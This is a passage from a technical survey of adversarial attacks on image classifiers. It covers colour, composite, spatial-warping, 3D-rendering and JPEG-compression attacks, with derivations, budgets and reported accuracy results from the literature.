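Laidlaw and Feizi chose a middle course with ReColorAdv, the recolouring attack of the previous section, in which pixels of the same colour change together. A pixel's colour c usually falls between grid points, so its new colour is a weighted average of the new colours θⱼ stored at the eight corners of the surrounding cube:

f(c) = Σ wⱼ(c) · θⱼ

The attack computes the change to each pixel by trilinear interpolation between grid points. Along one axis, with grid points at 0.4 and 0.6, a value of 0.45 gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the attack moves the first point up by 0.04 and leaves the second unchanged, the pixel's value rises by 0.03. In three dimensions, the weight of a corner is the product of its weights along the three axes.

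The derivative of the new colour with respect to θⱼ is the weight wⱼ(c), so the gradient at a grid point is the weighted sum of the gradients of all pixels with nearby colours. The grid lookup itself needs no differentiation because the clean colours stay fixed. As with the smoothing filter in the previous section, a limit on the grid points also holds for every colour between them.

The smoothness penalty applies to the change f(c) − c, not to f itself. Laidlaw and Feizi also considered requiring f to map similar colours to similar colours, but a function that turns the whole picture one shade of grey satisfies this requirement.

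#### The loss

The attack minimises the smoothness penalty plus the margin by which the correct class leads, which is

max( g_y − max over i ≠ y of gᵢ, 0 )

Here gᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, and y is the correct class. The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would reward a correct answer, so the formula above reverses them. Once the network misclassifies the image, the margin term is zero and has no gradient, so only the penalty affects the updates. It smooths the recolouring until the image drifts back to the edge of the correct class. The attack keeps the iteration with the lowest loss, so this drift does not undo its success.

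The search uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.001 and 300 steps. Adam's steps are usually about as large as the learning rate, so a parameter needs on the order of 100 steps to reach a limit of 0.1. The RGB version reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 8.2% with 100 steps and to 5.9% with 300.

#### The choice of colour space

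Equal numerical steps in RGB can look very unequal. Laidlaw and Feizi found bright green blotches in images attacked in RGB, and the images looked more natural when they used CIELUV, a colour space in which straight-line distance roughly matches the difference people see. CIELUV also separates lightness, L, from two colour coordinates, U and V, so the attacker can set different limits on changes in lightness and colour.

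The paper rescales each coordinate to run from 0 to 1 and allows a change of 0.06, which it gives as 6 units of L and 3 units of U and V. But under its rescaling formula, (U + 100)/200, a change of 0.06 is 12 units of U or V, so the U and V limits in a reimplementation can differ by a factor of four depending on whether it follows the stated units or the formula.

Recolouring images in CIELUV rather than RGB made the attack stronger as well as less visible. It cut the undefended network's accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 5.9% in RGB, and the gap was much wider on defended models. A network trained with TRADES, a method of training against L∞ noise, kept 81.3% accuracy under recolouring in RGB but only 59.2% in CIELUV. Testing only in RGB would have suggested that colour changes barely affected this model.

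On an undefended model, the attack lowered accuracy to 4.4% in CIELUV, 2.6% in YPbPr (a colour space for video signals) and 2.1% in a modified HSV. Neither YPbPr nor the modified HSV tracks human vision well, so their attacks may be stronger only because the changes are more visible. The modified HSV uses a hexagonal pyramid instead of the usual cone because Laidlaw and Feizi found the derivative of ordinary HSV too discontinuous for PGD.

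The same test included a much simpler attack with three separate curves, one each for red, green and blue. It reduced accuracy to 9.3%, compared with 8.2% for the full RGB grid. At the grid's resolution of 25 points per axis, three curves would need 75 parameters instead of 46,875. The full grid had a clearer advantage in CIELUV, where it reduced accuracy to 4.4%, compared with 8.4% for three curves.

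#### Accuracy alone and in combination

Laidlaw and Feizi also combined recolouring with L∞ noise of up to 8/255 and with a warping attack that moves pixels. They applied the attacks one after another and optimised all the parameters together. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks in percent, with recolouring in CIELUV.

| Trained against | Clean | Recolouring | Noise | Warping | Recolouring + noise | All three |
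|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Recolouring + noise | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All three | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Noise (TRADES) | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

Combining attacks can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. Suppose two grey pixels both have the value 0.8, and the attacker may scale the whole image by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03. Scaling can lower both pixels to 0.72, and noise can then raise the first to 0.75. Noise alone could not have moved the second pixel by 0.08, and scaling alone would have kept the two pixels equal. Adding noise to a recoloured image increased the visible difference, as measured by LPIPS, only slightly and sometimes reduced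 it.

Training against noise protected better against recolouring than training against recolouring did, but it lowered accuracy on clean images. A network that first converted every image to greyscale was still vulnerable. Its accuracy fell to 4.1% under recolouring, because the attack can change how light each colour is.

The fourth row shows that the combined search missed some successful attacks. Warping alone reduced that model's accuracy to 2.7%, but all three attacks together reduced it only to 4.6%. An attacker with all three can always set the recolouring and the noise to zero, so the true worst-case accuracy under the combination cannot be above 2.7%.

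### Composite attacks

Hsiung and colleagues build their composite attack from the four adjustments above, rotation by up to 10° either way, and L∞ noise. They optimise these transformations one at a time, using component-wise PGD. The attacker applies the first transformation with a random δ from its interval, improves δ for up to ten steps, then fixes it and passes the resulting image to the next transformation. Each step is an ordinary PGD step that computes the loss on the image produced by the current transformation, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through later ones.

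For a single parameter, taking the sign of the gradient means that every step has full length. The paper sets the step size to 2.5 times the width of the interval, divided by twice the number of steps. With ten steps this is 0.05 for brightness and 2.5° for rotation, but 45° for hue, which is large enough that the search can easily step over a narrow peak. The attack stops as soon as the model errs. Without this rule its success rate fell by about two points, which suggests that the search sometimes finds a successful transformation and then moves away from it.

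Optimising all six components together was less effective than optimising them one at a time. Against a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network, the one-at-a-time search made the network misclassify 95.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 72.0% for the joint search. For a given order of components, both searches cover the same parameters and limits, so the difference is a failure of the joint search and not a property of the model. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the joint problem is harder because it has more variables. They also report that component-wise PGD outperformed a grid search over the strengths with much less computation.

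Transformations that each lower accuracy slightly can lower it much more when combined. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 kept 50.9% accuracy under hue alone, 45.8% with saturation added, 33.4% with rotation, 25.8% with brightness, 21.1% with contrast and zero with noise. The next table compares three ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, in percent. The third went through generalised adversarial training, which continues training a noise-resistant model on composite attacks.

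| Model | Clean | Five without noise, random order | Five without noise, optimised order | All six, optimised order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 31.2 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Noise-trained | 62.4 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Composite-trained | 60.0 | 43.5 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

The composite-trained model paid for its gains with some of its resistance to noise alone, which fell from 33.5% to 25.2%.

Hsiung and colleagues also argue that composite attacks rank models differently from standard noise attacks. Across ten leading noise-robust models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of test was 0.36 to 0.38. But the two versions of their own attack, with random and optimised order, correlated at only 0.16. With ten models, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these figures don't settle whether the rankings really differ.

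### Making the order differentiable

The order of the transformations affects the result. Brightening a value of 0.5 by 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. Clipping adds to the difference because later transformations cannot restore detail that an earlier one clipped to white.

In a test with pairs of attacks on the noise-trained ImageNet model, contrast followed by noise succeeded on 58.2% of the images, and noise followed by contrast on 48.8%. With rotation in place of contrast, the figures were 60.6% and 52.5%. Part of these gaps arises because component-wise PGD fits the noise to the current image without including the later rotation or contrast change, which then disturbs the noise pattern.

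An order is a discrete choice and has no gradient. Hsiung and colleagues therefore replace it with a table Z of n × n numbers between 0 and 1, in which z_ij is the weight of transformation j at position i, and every row and column adds up to one. An actual order is a table of zeros and ones. For anything in between, they construct a surrogate image in which each position applies a blend of all the transformations:

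xᵢ = Σⱼ z_ij · Aⱼ(xᵢ₋₁), with x₀ the clean image

The final xₙ varies smoothly with Z, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each weight. One update is

Z ← S( exp( Z + ∂L/∂Z ) )

where S stands for 20 rounds of Sinkhorn normalisation, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until they all add up to one. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching items one to one, then converts Z into an order. The paper's formula simply takes the largest entry in each row, but this could select one transformation twice, which the matching prevents. The attack reruns component-wise PGD in the new order, for at most five rounds.

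The brightness and contrast example shows the relaxation at work. Let p be the weight on "brightness first". For a pixel of 0.5, the two-step blend works out to

0.85 + 0.045p + 0.015p²

The pixel's value is 0.85 at p = 0 and 0.91 at p = 1, the same values that the two real orders produce. If a brighter pixel raises the loss, the gradient with respect to p is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so gradient ascent moves p towards 1, the order with the higher loss.

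Blending a rotated image with an unrotated one gives a double exposure that no real order of transformations can produce, and the gradient at such an image is not guaranteed to indicate which order is best. The gradient with respect to the early positions in the sequence also has to pass through the conversion to HSV, which is unstable near grey.

Optimised orders reduced accuracy more than random ones. For the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network under all six attacks, accuracy was 10.8% with random orders and 3.7% with optimised ones, and the difference was statistically significant for every model over ten runs. However, the two modes may not have had the same number of tries, which would make the comparison less fair. The paper's pseudocode runs both in the same loop, reshuffling the attacks each round in random mode, but the text states the five-round limit only for order scheduling.

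### Evolutionary search and plain enumeration

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) search over sequences without gradients in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*. They drop the noise component and let a transformation appear more than once, in sequences of up to eight. To keep the total change in bounds, they divide a transformation's allowed interval among its repeats, so each of two rotations can turn the image up to 5° either way instead of 10°.

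The search keeps a population of 20 sequences for 20 generations, recombining and mutating them and selecting for low accuracy and a small L2 distance from the original images. It then takes a good sequence, tries changing one position at a time, and then tries lengthening it. The gradient still sets the strength of each transformation. On CIFAR-10, the search produced the sequence rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation, brightness. It used a single VGG19 network, but the sequence also worked better than the standard one on four other networks.

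| Attack on VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Five transformations, fixed order | 43.3% | 51 s |
| Evolved sequence of seven, fixed order | 30.1% | 46 s |
| Five transformations, order optimised by gradient | 20.6% | 381 s |
| Evolved sequence of seven, order optimised by gradient | 13.7% | 315 s |

The gradient method found more failures than the evolved sequence but took about eight times as long. It adapts the order of transformations to each batch of images and reruns the attack several times, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better orders and how much from more attempts.

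Allowing transformations to repeat strengthened the attack more than searching their order more carefully did. Against a noise-trained ImageNet model, a random search over orders of the five transformations reduced accuracy to 50.8%, and a neighbourhood search reduced it to 46.5%. With repeats allowed, the same two methods reduced it to 38.6% and 30.8%. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to random starts, since each repeat draws a new starting value that may help the search escape a poor local maximum. Their own test supports this only weakly, because splitting one rotation into three lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 60.3%. They also concede that splitting the interval does not strictly preserve the original limit on the total change. A fairer control would give the sequence without repeats the same number of restarts.

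Neither paper reports trying every order, although this is practical for the original problem. Five transformations have 120 orders. At 51 seconds each, running them all on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 100 minutes, and less if images are dropped once an order has broken them. With the same search for the strengths, the gradient relaxation cannot find anything that enumeration would miss, but it takes about six minutes instead of 100. The random search of Sun and colleagues missed an order that was over four points better, and trying all 120 would have ruled out such a miss.

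Testing every sequence becomes impractical as sequences grow. Six transformations can be ordered in 720 ways and eight in 40,320. If transformations can repeat, five of them produce 487,500 sequences of five to eight steps, and testing them all on the 500 images that Sun and colleagues used for their search would take about two weeks at the speed they report. Problems of that size need a heuristic. Running it first on shorter sequences, where every order can be tested, would show how often it finds the best one.

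## Rotation, translation and warping attacks

Unlike colour attacks, which change pixel values in place, spatial attacks move the existing colours by rotating, shifting or warping the image. An image has values only at whole-number positions, so to move its content by a third of a pixel, the attack's designer has to choose how to compute the values in between, and that choice also determines the gradient.

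### From moved pixels to a differentiable image

Engstrom and colleagues define their attack by where each point of the picture goes. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), a rotation by θ followed by a shift δ = (δu, δv) takes the point p = (u, v) to p′ = R(θ)p + δ, or

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Copying each pixel to its new position would leave holes in some places and put two pixels in others. The spatial transformer of Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, works backwards instead. They designed it as a network component that straightens or crops its own input, and it computes, for every pixel p′ of the output, the location in the input that its value comes from:

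q = R(−θ)(p′ − δ)

Every output pixel then gets exactly one value. Code that passes the forward matrix straight to the sampler computes q = R(θ)p′ + δ, which turns the picture the other way. The reversed direction is harmless when the allowed angles are symmetric around zero, but the code also rotates the shift. With a 30° turn, a shift of 3 pixels along each axis can become 4.1 pixels along one of them, which exceeds the intended limit. The transformer's coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, so a shift of 3 pixels in a 32-pixel image must be entered as about 0.19. In these coordinates, a rotation matrix that is not corrected for the aspect ratio also skews any image that is not square.

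The location q usually falls between pixels. Rounding it to the nearest one makes the output constant until q crosses a boundary, so the derivative is zero. Bilinear interpolation averages the surrounding pixels instead:

x′(p′) = Σ x(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |q_u − m|) · max(0, 1 − |q_v − n|)

The sum runs over all pixels (m, n) of the input, but only the four around q have nonzero weight. If their values are a and b in the upper row and c and d in the lower row, and q lies a fraction s of the way across and t of the way down, then

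x′ = (1 − s)(1 − t)a + s(1 − t)b + (1 − s)t·c + s·t·d

∂x′/∂s = (1 − t)(b − a) + t(d − c)

The derivative of the interpolated value with respect to horizontal position is the local slope of the image, the difference between the right and left neighbours. For example, a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 0.2 to the next pixel, with value 0.6, the interpolated value is 0.3 and the slope is 0.4 per pixel.

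The slope jumps whenever q crosses a row or column of pixel centres. One such jump is harmless, but at zero rotation and zero shift every q lies exactly on a pixel centre, so a search that starts from the clean image starts at a jump for every pixel. At these points, the derivative as Jaderberg and colleagues print it gives the pixel's own brightness instead of a slope. Code that rounds q down and subtracts neighbouring pixels gets a proper one-sided slope. Starting from random parameters, as Engstrom and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

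Interpolation also blurs the image. A half-pixel shift can turn one-pixel-wide stripes of 0 and 1 into uniform grey, so a small shift also tests the model's resistance to blur. In addition, the gradient at each sampled point depends on only four pixels, so it carries no information about an edge two pixels away. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) attributes poor gradients in spatial transformers to bilinear sampling and replaces it with a linear approximation built from several samples. The paper is about training networks, but an attacker could use the same gradient for the search and ordinary interpolation for the final image.

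### The gradient with respect to the angle

Differentiating the rotation formulas at θ = 0 gives (−v, u). A point at distance r from the centre therefore moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre, by r pixels per radian. One degree is 0.01745 radians, so a one-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 1.75 pixels, and the corner of a 224 × 224 image, 158 pixels from the centre, by about 2.8.

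When content moves in one direction, the new value at a fixed pixel comes from the opposite direction. The change in that pixel is therefore minus the slope of the image along (−v, u):

∂x′/∂θ = v · ∂x/∂u − u · ∂x/∂v

Let g(u, v) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixel at (u, v). The chain rule then gives

dL/dθ = Σ g(u, v) · ( v · ∂x/∂u − u · ∂x/∂v )

with the sum over all pixels and colour channels. Multiplying by π/180 converts the result to degrees. At other angles the formula still holds if the coordinates and slopes in the bracket are those at the source location q. For a horizontal shift of an unrotated image, the derivative is −Σ g · ∂x/∂u.

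If a pixel is at (100, 0) and brightness rises by 0.02 per pixel in the v direction, the derivative of its brightness with respect to the rotation angle is −100 × 0.02 = −2 per radian. That is −0.035 per degree, or almost 9 of the 255 brightness steps, so a one-degree turn changes a pixel by about twice the usual L∞ limit of 4/255 even where the shading is gentle. In a patch of uniform sky, the slopes are zero and the pixel contributes nothing.

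This derivative describes only very small rotations. A bilinear slope is valid for at most one pixel of movement, and a rotation of 0.36° moves the corner of a 224 × 224 image that far. A 30° rotation moves the corner 83 pixels, past whatever edges lie in between. This helps explain why gradient search does badly on angles.

### What fills the empty corners

Rotating or translating an image leaves part of the frame uncovered and pushes some content out of it. Rotating a square image by 30° uncovers 15.5% of the frame, and moving a 32×32 image by 3 pixels along both axes uncovers 18%. The border between the image and the filler in the uncovered area contributes to the gradient like any other edge, so a search can raise the loss by sliding a blank wedge over an informative part of the image.

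Engstrom and colleagues fill the gaps with black by default, which adds dark wedges with straight edges. They also tried reflecting the picture at its border, which avoids the wedges but may duplicate part of the object. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks when a grid search picks the worst rotation and shift.

| Training | Black fill | Reflected fill |
|---|---|---|
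| Ordinary | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Against L∞ noise | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Random rotations and shifts, black fill | 59.9 | 40.6 |
| Random rotations and shifts, reflected fill | 41.5 | 54.0 |
| Random rotations and shifts, either fill at random | 57.0 | 52.6 |

Networks trained with only one kind of fill lost 12 to 19 points when tested with the other, so part of their apparent robustness to rotation came from training on the same fill. The three-point gap for the ordinary network is much less meaningful, because the paper's main results give 2.8% for what seems to be the same black-fill test.

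A third option is to enlarge the canvas, surrounding the image with enough black that nothing leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on such images to test whether lost content explained the errors. It did not, since the grid search still cut accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. With shifts alone, the CIFAR-10 network kept 83.4% accuracy on the large canvas, compared with 66.2% for the ordinary network in the ordinary frame. On ImageNet, the large-canvas network did worse, with 28.0% against 60.4%. These comparisons change the network as well as the padding. A cleaner control would paint the same wedges onto the unrotated image and measure how much they alone reduce accuracy.

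### stAdv: one displacement per pixel

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018) replaces the single angle with a separate displacement for each pixel. Its attack, stAdv, stores a vector fₚ = (Δu, Δv) for each output pixel p and reads the input at p + fₚ by bilinear interpolation. The derivative with respect to each displacement is g times the local slope, so the effects of different pixels cannot cancel as they do for a rotation.

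To keep the warp smooth, Xiao and colleagues penalise differences between neighbouring displacements, as ReColorAdv does for colours. For a chosen wrong class t, with gᵢ now standing for the network's raw score for class i, they minimise

max( max over i ≠ t of gᵢ − g_t, 0 ) + τ · Σ ‖fₚ − f_q‖₂

where q runs over the neighbours of each pixel p. They set τ to 0.05 and use L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from earlier gradients. The first term reaches zero once class t leads.

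The penalty measures distortion. Shifting the whole picture adds no penalty because every pixel has the same displacement. Rotating a 28 × 28 digit by one degree makes the displacements of each pair of neighbouring pixels differ by 0.01745 pixels, which adds up to a penalty of about 2.6 in units of the network's scores. The square root in the norm has no derivative when two neighbours move identically, as they do at the start, so an implementation needs a small constant under the root.

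Against undefended networks, stAdv produced the chosen wrong label in at least 99.95% of attempts on three MNIST networks, and in 99.6% and 98.8% on two CIFAR-10 networks. Against networks trained on L∞ noise, Xiao and colleagues found that it succeeded in 28% to 50% of attempts. On a ResNet-32 trained with PGD, the rate was 49.2%, compared with 21.4% for a strong pixel attack limited to 8/255. These two rates are not a fair comparison of the attacks' strength, because the pixel attack had a hard limit and stAdv had only a penalty. They do show that networks trained on noise are still vulnerable to warps that few people would notice. When 93 online workers saw originals and their warped versions side by side for two seconds, they picked the warped one as more realistic in 47.0% of trials, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart.

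The displacements gather along the edges of objects, because moving a pixel within a flat area changes nothing and so produces no gradient. When the attack made a network label a mountain bike as a goldfish, dog or cat, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike. *SSTA* (2023) explicitly confines the displacements to a mask over the salient part of the picture and optimises them with AdamW.

Blurring is a natural defence against a fine warp. A 3 × 3 average filter restored accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images to only 45% to 50%. When Xiao and colleagues attacked the network with the filter included, their success rate returned to nearly 100%.

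The size of these warps is hard to judge because the unit of the reported figures is unclear. The root-mean-square displacement is given as 0.0002 for ImageNet-sized images, 0.003 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for MNIST. The unit can hardly be pixels, since a displacement of 0.0002 pixels changes a pixel value by at most a twentieth of one brightness step, which saving the image would erase. If the unit is the width or half-width of the image, the MNIST warps average 0.7 to 1.5 pixels and the ImageNet warps only 0.03 to 0.06.

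### Elastic: a filter in place of the penalty

Elastic, the warping attack in ImageNet-UA, keeps stAdv's bilinear sampling but obtains the displacements V by smoothing a free field W with a Gaussian filter G:

V = G ∗ W, x′(p) = x(p + V(p))

PGD optimises W. In an earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues use a 25 × 25 filter with a standard deviation of about 3 pixels and limit every entry of W to ε. The filter only averages these entries, so ε is an exact limit on how far any pixel can move along either axis.

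In the later version, Kaufmann and colleagues limit the L2 norm of W to 0.25 at medium strength, with 100 steps of 0.003. This unit can't be pixels either, because unoptimised warps alone lowered a ResNet-50 from 75.2% to 62.8%, far more than displacements with a total norm of a quarter of a pixel could do. In the sampler's coordinates from −1 to 1, the budget corresponds to 28 pixels on a 224-pixel image. Assuming that unit and the same filter, the limits on different movements are very unequal:

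| Movement | Largest amount within the budget |
|---|---|
| One pixel, with its neighbours following smoothly | 2.6 pixels |
| The whole picture shifted | 0.125 pixels |
| The whole picture rotated | 0.08° |

An L2 budget adds up the movement of all 50,176 pixels, so it allows a local bulge but almost no global motion. A model's Elastic score is therefore no evidence of how it handles rotations, even though every rotation is a displacement field. The L∞ version does let the attacker shift the entire picture by ε.

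Kaufmann and colleagues found that resistance to L∞ noise only partly carried over to the Elastic attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 4.4% accuracy under Elastic, and one trained against L∞ noise of 8/255 kept 11.8%. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a large modern network with no such training, kept 42.5%, although L∞ noise reduced its accuracy to zero. A smaller ConvNeXt trained against the noise kept 58.0% under L∞ noise but 23.8% under Elastic. The warps reduced human accuracy only slightly, from 95.4% on clean images to 92.0% on attacked ones.

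### Klotski and Whirlpool

An attack can also shift groups of pixels, rather than the whole picture or each pixel separately. Klotski, another ImageNet-UA attack, cuts the image into blocks and optimises a separate translation for each. The gradient for a block is the shift formula summed over that block alone, so terms cancel only within blocks. Neighbouring blocks can move out of alignment, so Klotski can break an outline that Elastic could only bend. Kaufmann and colleagues use an L∞ limit of 0.1 at medium strength and 50 steps of 0.01.

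Whirlpool twists the image around several centres, and PGD optimises the strength of each twist. A simple way to build a twist is to rotate each pixel about its centre by an angle k · h(r), where k is the strength, r is the pixel's distance from the centre, and h falls smoothly from 1 at the centre to 0 at some distance. The derivative with respect to k is the rotation formula above, with coordinates measured from that centre and each pixel weighted by h(r). Whirlpool's medium budget is an L2 norm of 40, with 40 steps of size 4.

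Neither attack is among the eight that Kaufmann and colleagues showed to human raters. An evaluator who uses either one should check that people can still recognise the images, particularly after Klotski, which can separate the parts of an object.

### Moving objects in three dimensions

To show the far side of a bus, an attacker needs a three-dimensional scene, because warping a photograph cannot reveal it. The attacker also needs a differentiable renderer, a program that computes an image from the scene together with the derivatives of its pixels. The renderer replaces A, and δ can be any part of the scene description. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 28 papers, 24 of which describe attacks. Fifteen alter the texture of objects, seven their shape, five their pose, two the lighting and one the camera. Shadows, the shape of light sources, lens distortion and focus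 remain largely unexplored.

Six numbers describe an object's pose, three for position and three for rotation. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li et al., 2018) encodes each angle as its cosine and sine, so the search can cross from 360° to 0° without a jump. The paper reports that turns of only 8° to 10° could make Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, misclassify an object it had recognised. Across random poses, the classifier labelled the median object correctly only 3.1% of the time, though many of these poses were upside down or far from the camera. The paper's differentiable renderer was several orders of magnitude slower than an ordinary one and produced worse images. With so few parameters, Alcorn and colleagues could also estimate the gradient by rendering the scene twice for each number, with the number slightly increased and then slightly decreased.

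#### Edges that hide one another

Changing the colour of a surface changes the pixels smoothly. Moving an object is harder to differentiate, because a ray of light at its outline hits either the object or the background. If a white object on a black background covers a one-unit-wide pixel from the left edge up to position θ, the pixel's brightness is θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is 1. But a renderer estimates the brightness by averaging sample points. Each point is either white or black and has a derivative of zero, so the average of the derivatives is also zero. *Real Cameras are Radiometric* (2026) points out that automatic differentiation of a sampled image misses this contribution from the moving edge.

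Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs*, write the full derivative of the light I arriving at a point as two integrals:

∂I/∂θ = ∫ ∂f/∂θ dσ + ∫ over edges of v · Δf dτ

The first integral covers smooth changes in the light f from each direction. In the second, v is the speed at which an edge moves and Δf is the jump in brightness across it. For the white object, the first integral is zero and the second is 1 × 1. Leaving out the second integral can stop a search. In an experiment in *Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing* (2026), an optimiser had to move a displaced bar back into place using only the shadow it cast. With the second integral, the bar was back within about 40 iterations. Without it, the gradient was zero and the bar never moved.

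Some early shape attacks left this term out. Hull and colleagues write the update of Liu and colleagues' attack as a chain from the loss to the pixels, then to the directions the surfaces face, and then to the corners of the mesh. That chain captures how shading changes when a surface tilts, but not how the outline moves.

Current tools recover the edge term in several ways, each with a cost:

- The library in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) blends the colours of neighbouring pixels where an outline passes between them. It can miss outlines on very finely divided meshes, and those pixels then get no gradient from visibility.
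- Wang and colleagues render hard surfaces as usual, but for the gradient they count rays that pass very close to a surface as if they touched its edge. This introduces a small bias and needs little extra machinery.
- Mitsuba 3, a research renderer, samples the edges separately. *Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering* (2026) uses it with 32 samples per pixel for the smooth part and 16 for the edges, and still clips the largest one percent of the gradients on mesh corners.
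- Soft renderers, which *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) surveys, blur the outlines in the image itself, so an attack may exploit the blur and fail on a sharp rendering.

Scenes made of semi-transparent volumes, such as neural radiance fields and Gaussian splats, have no hard surfaces and are differentiable throughout. For ordinary surfaces, the survey *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) still lists visibility as a central challenge. Even an exact edge term accounts only for edges that already affect the image. If a parked van completely hides a pedestrian who casts no visible shadow or reflection, the gradient with respect to the pedestrian's position is zero, even though moving them half a metre might bring them into view and change the model's output. An attacker has to try several starting points to find such positions.

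## Compression attacks and gradients through rounding

JPEG compression rounds numbers to save space, and the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Attack designers therefore substitute a made-up derivative, called a surrogate gradient. In *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, Reich (2023) ran the same attack with five approximations of rounding, and the classifier's accuracy ranged from 14% to 40% depending on which one was used.

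### How JPEG changes an image

JPEG first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Cb = 128 − 0.169R − 0.331G + 0.5B

Cr = 128 + 0.5R − 0.419G − 0.081B

People see less fine detail in colour than in brightness, so JPEG averages the colour values over squares of 2 × 2 pixels and keeps one value per square. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values. The discrete cosine transform rewrites a block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, which range from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. If bᵢⱼ are the values in the block, the coefficient (the amount) of the pattern with frequencies u and v is

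c = ¼ · α(u) · α(v) · Σ bᵢⱼ · cos((2i + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2j + 1)vπ/16)

where α(0) = 1/√2 and α is 1 for every other frequency.

JPEG divides each coefficient by an entry Q from a quantisation table, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. To display the image, a decoder multiplies by Q, reverses the cosine transform, enlarges the colour channels and converts back to RGB. A coefficient of 37 with a table entry of 10 becomes 3.7, then 4, and the decoder returns 40. Entries in the standard brightness table run from 10 for a coarse pattern to 121 for a fine one, so fine detail often rounds to zero.

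A quality setting q scales the table. The encoder computes s = 5000/q if q is below 50 and s = 200 − 2q otherwise, replaces each entry Q with (sQ + 50)/100 rounded down, and clips the result to between 1 and 255. Quality 50 leaves the table unchanged and quality 25 doubles it.

Most of this is easy to differentiate. As *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) points out, the colour conversion and the cosine transform are matrix multiplications. Averaging is also a matrix multiplication, and division by a fixed Q has a slope of 1/Q. The encoder also packs the whole numbers into a smaller file, but this loses nothing, so a simulation can skip it. The other two steps, rounding and clipping, remove gradients. Rounding affects every coefficient, while clipping the decoded pixels to the range 0 to 255 affects only pixels outside that range.

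### Searching for the worst artefacts

"JPEG attack" can mean a search for the compression-like artefacts that do the most damage, or a search for ordinary pixel noise that still works after the image is compressed. Only the second search has to differentiate through rounding.

For the JPEG attack in ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues search for artefacts by perturbing the cosine coefficients. With D for the decoding steps that follow the multiplication by Q, an attack of this kind has the form

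A(x, δ) = D( Q · (c/Q + δ) )

The clean coefficients c stay constant during the search, so the designer can round c/Q beforehand without needing a derivative. The derivative of the pixels with respect to one entry of δ is Q times that entry's cosine pattern. Under an L∞ limit, the projection clips each entry of δ to the allowed range. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 brightness coefficients and 25,088 colour coefficients, which together are half as many parameters as in a free pixel attack.

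In this formula, δ counts quantisation steps, so the same ε permits much larger changes to fine patterns than to coarse ones. Changing the coefficient with table entry 10 by one step moves a pixel by at most 1.6 of the 255 brightness levels, while one step for the finest pattern, with entry 99, moves it by up to 24. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients* (Sielmann, 2023) also perturbs coefficients directly and gives the attacker separate control over each channel and frequency.

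The results look like compression artefacts, but a real encoder might never produce them. If the starting coefficients are whole numbers and ε is below 0.5, saving the attacked image at the same quality rounds every coefficient back to its starting value and erases the attack.

An attacker who may only compress the image can choose from about 99 JPEG quality settings, and trying them all takes about 99 forward passes. JPEG also accepts custom quantization tables, with 64 entries for brightness and 64 for colour, which allow too many combinations to enumerate. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) includes code that provides a gradient with respect to the tables, but this gradient needs checking against real tables. For example, a coefficient of 37 decodes to 36, 40 or 33 when the table entry is 9, 10 or 11, respectively. At 10, the exact derivative with respect to the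 entry is +4, which is right for a step down to 9 but has the wrong sign for a step up to 11.

### Noise that survives compression

In the other problem, δ is ordinary pixel noise and JPEG comes after it:

maximise L(f(JPEG(x + δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Shin and Song (2017) studied this in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* because several papers had proposed compressing images as a defence, in the hope that JPEG would discard the noise and keep what matters for classification.

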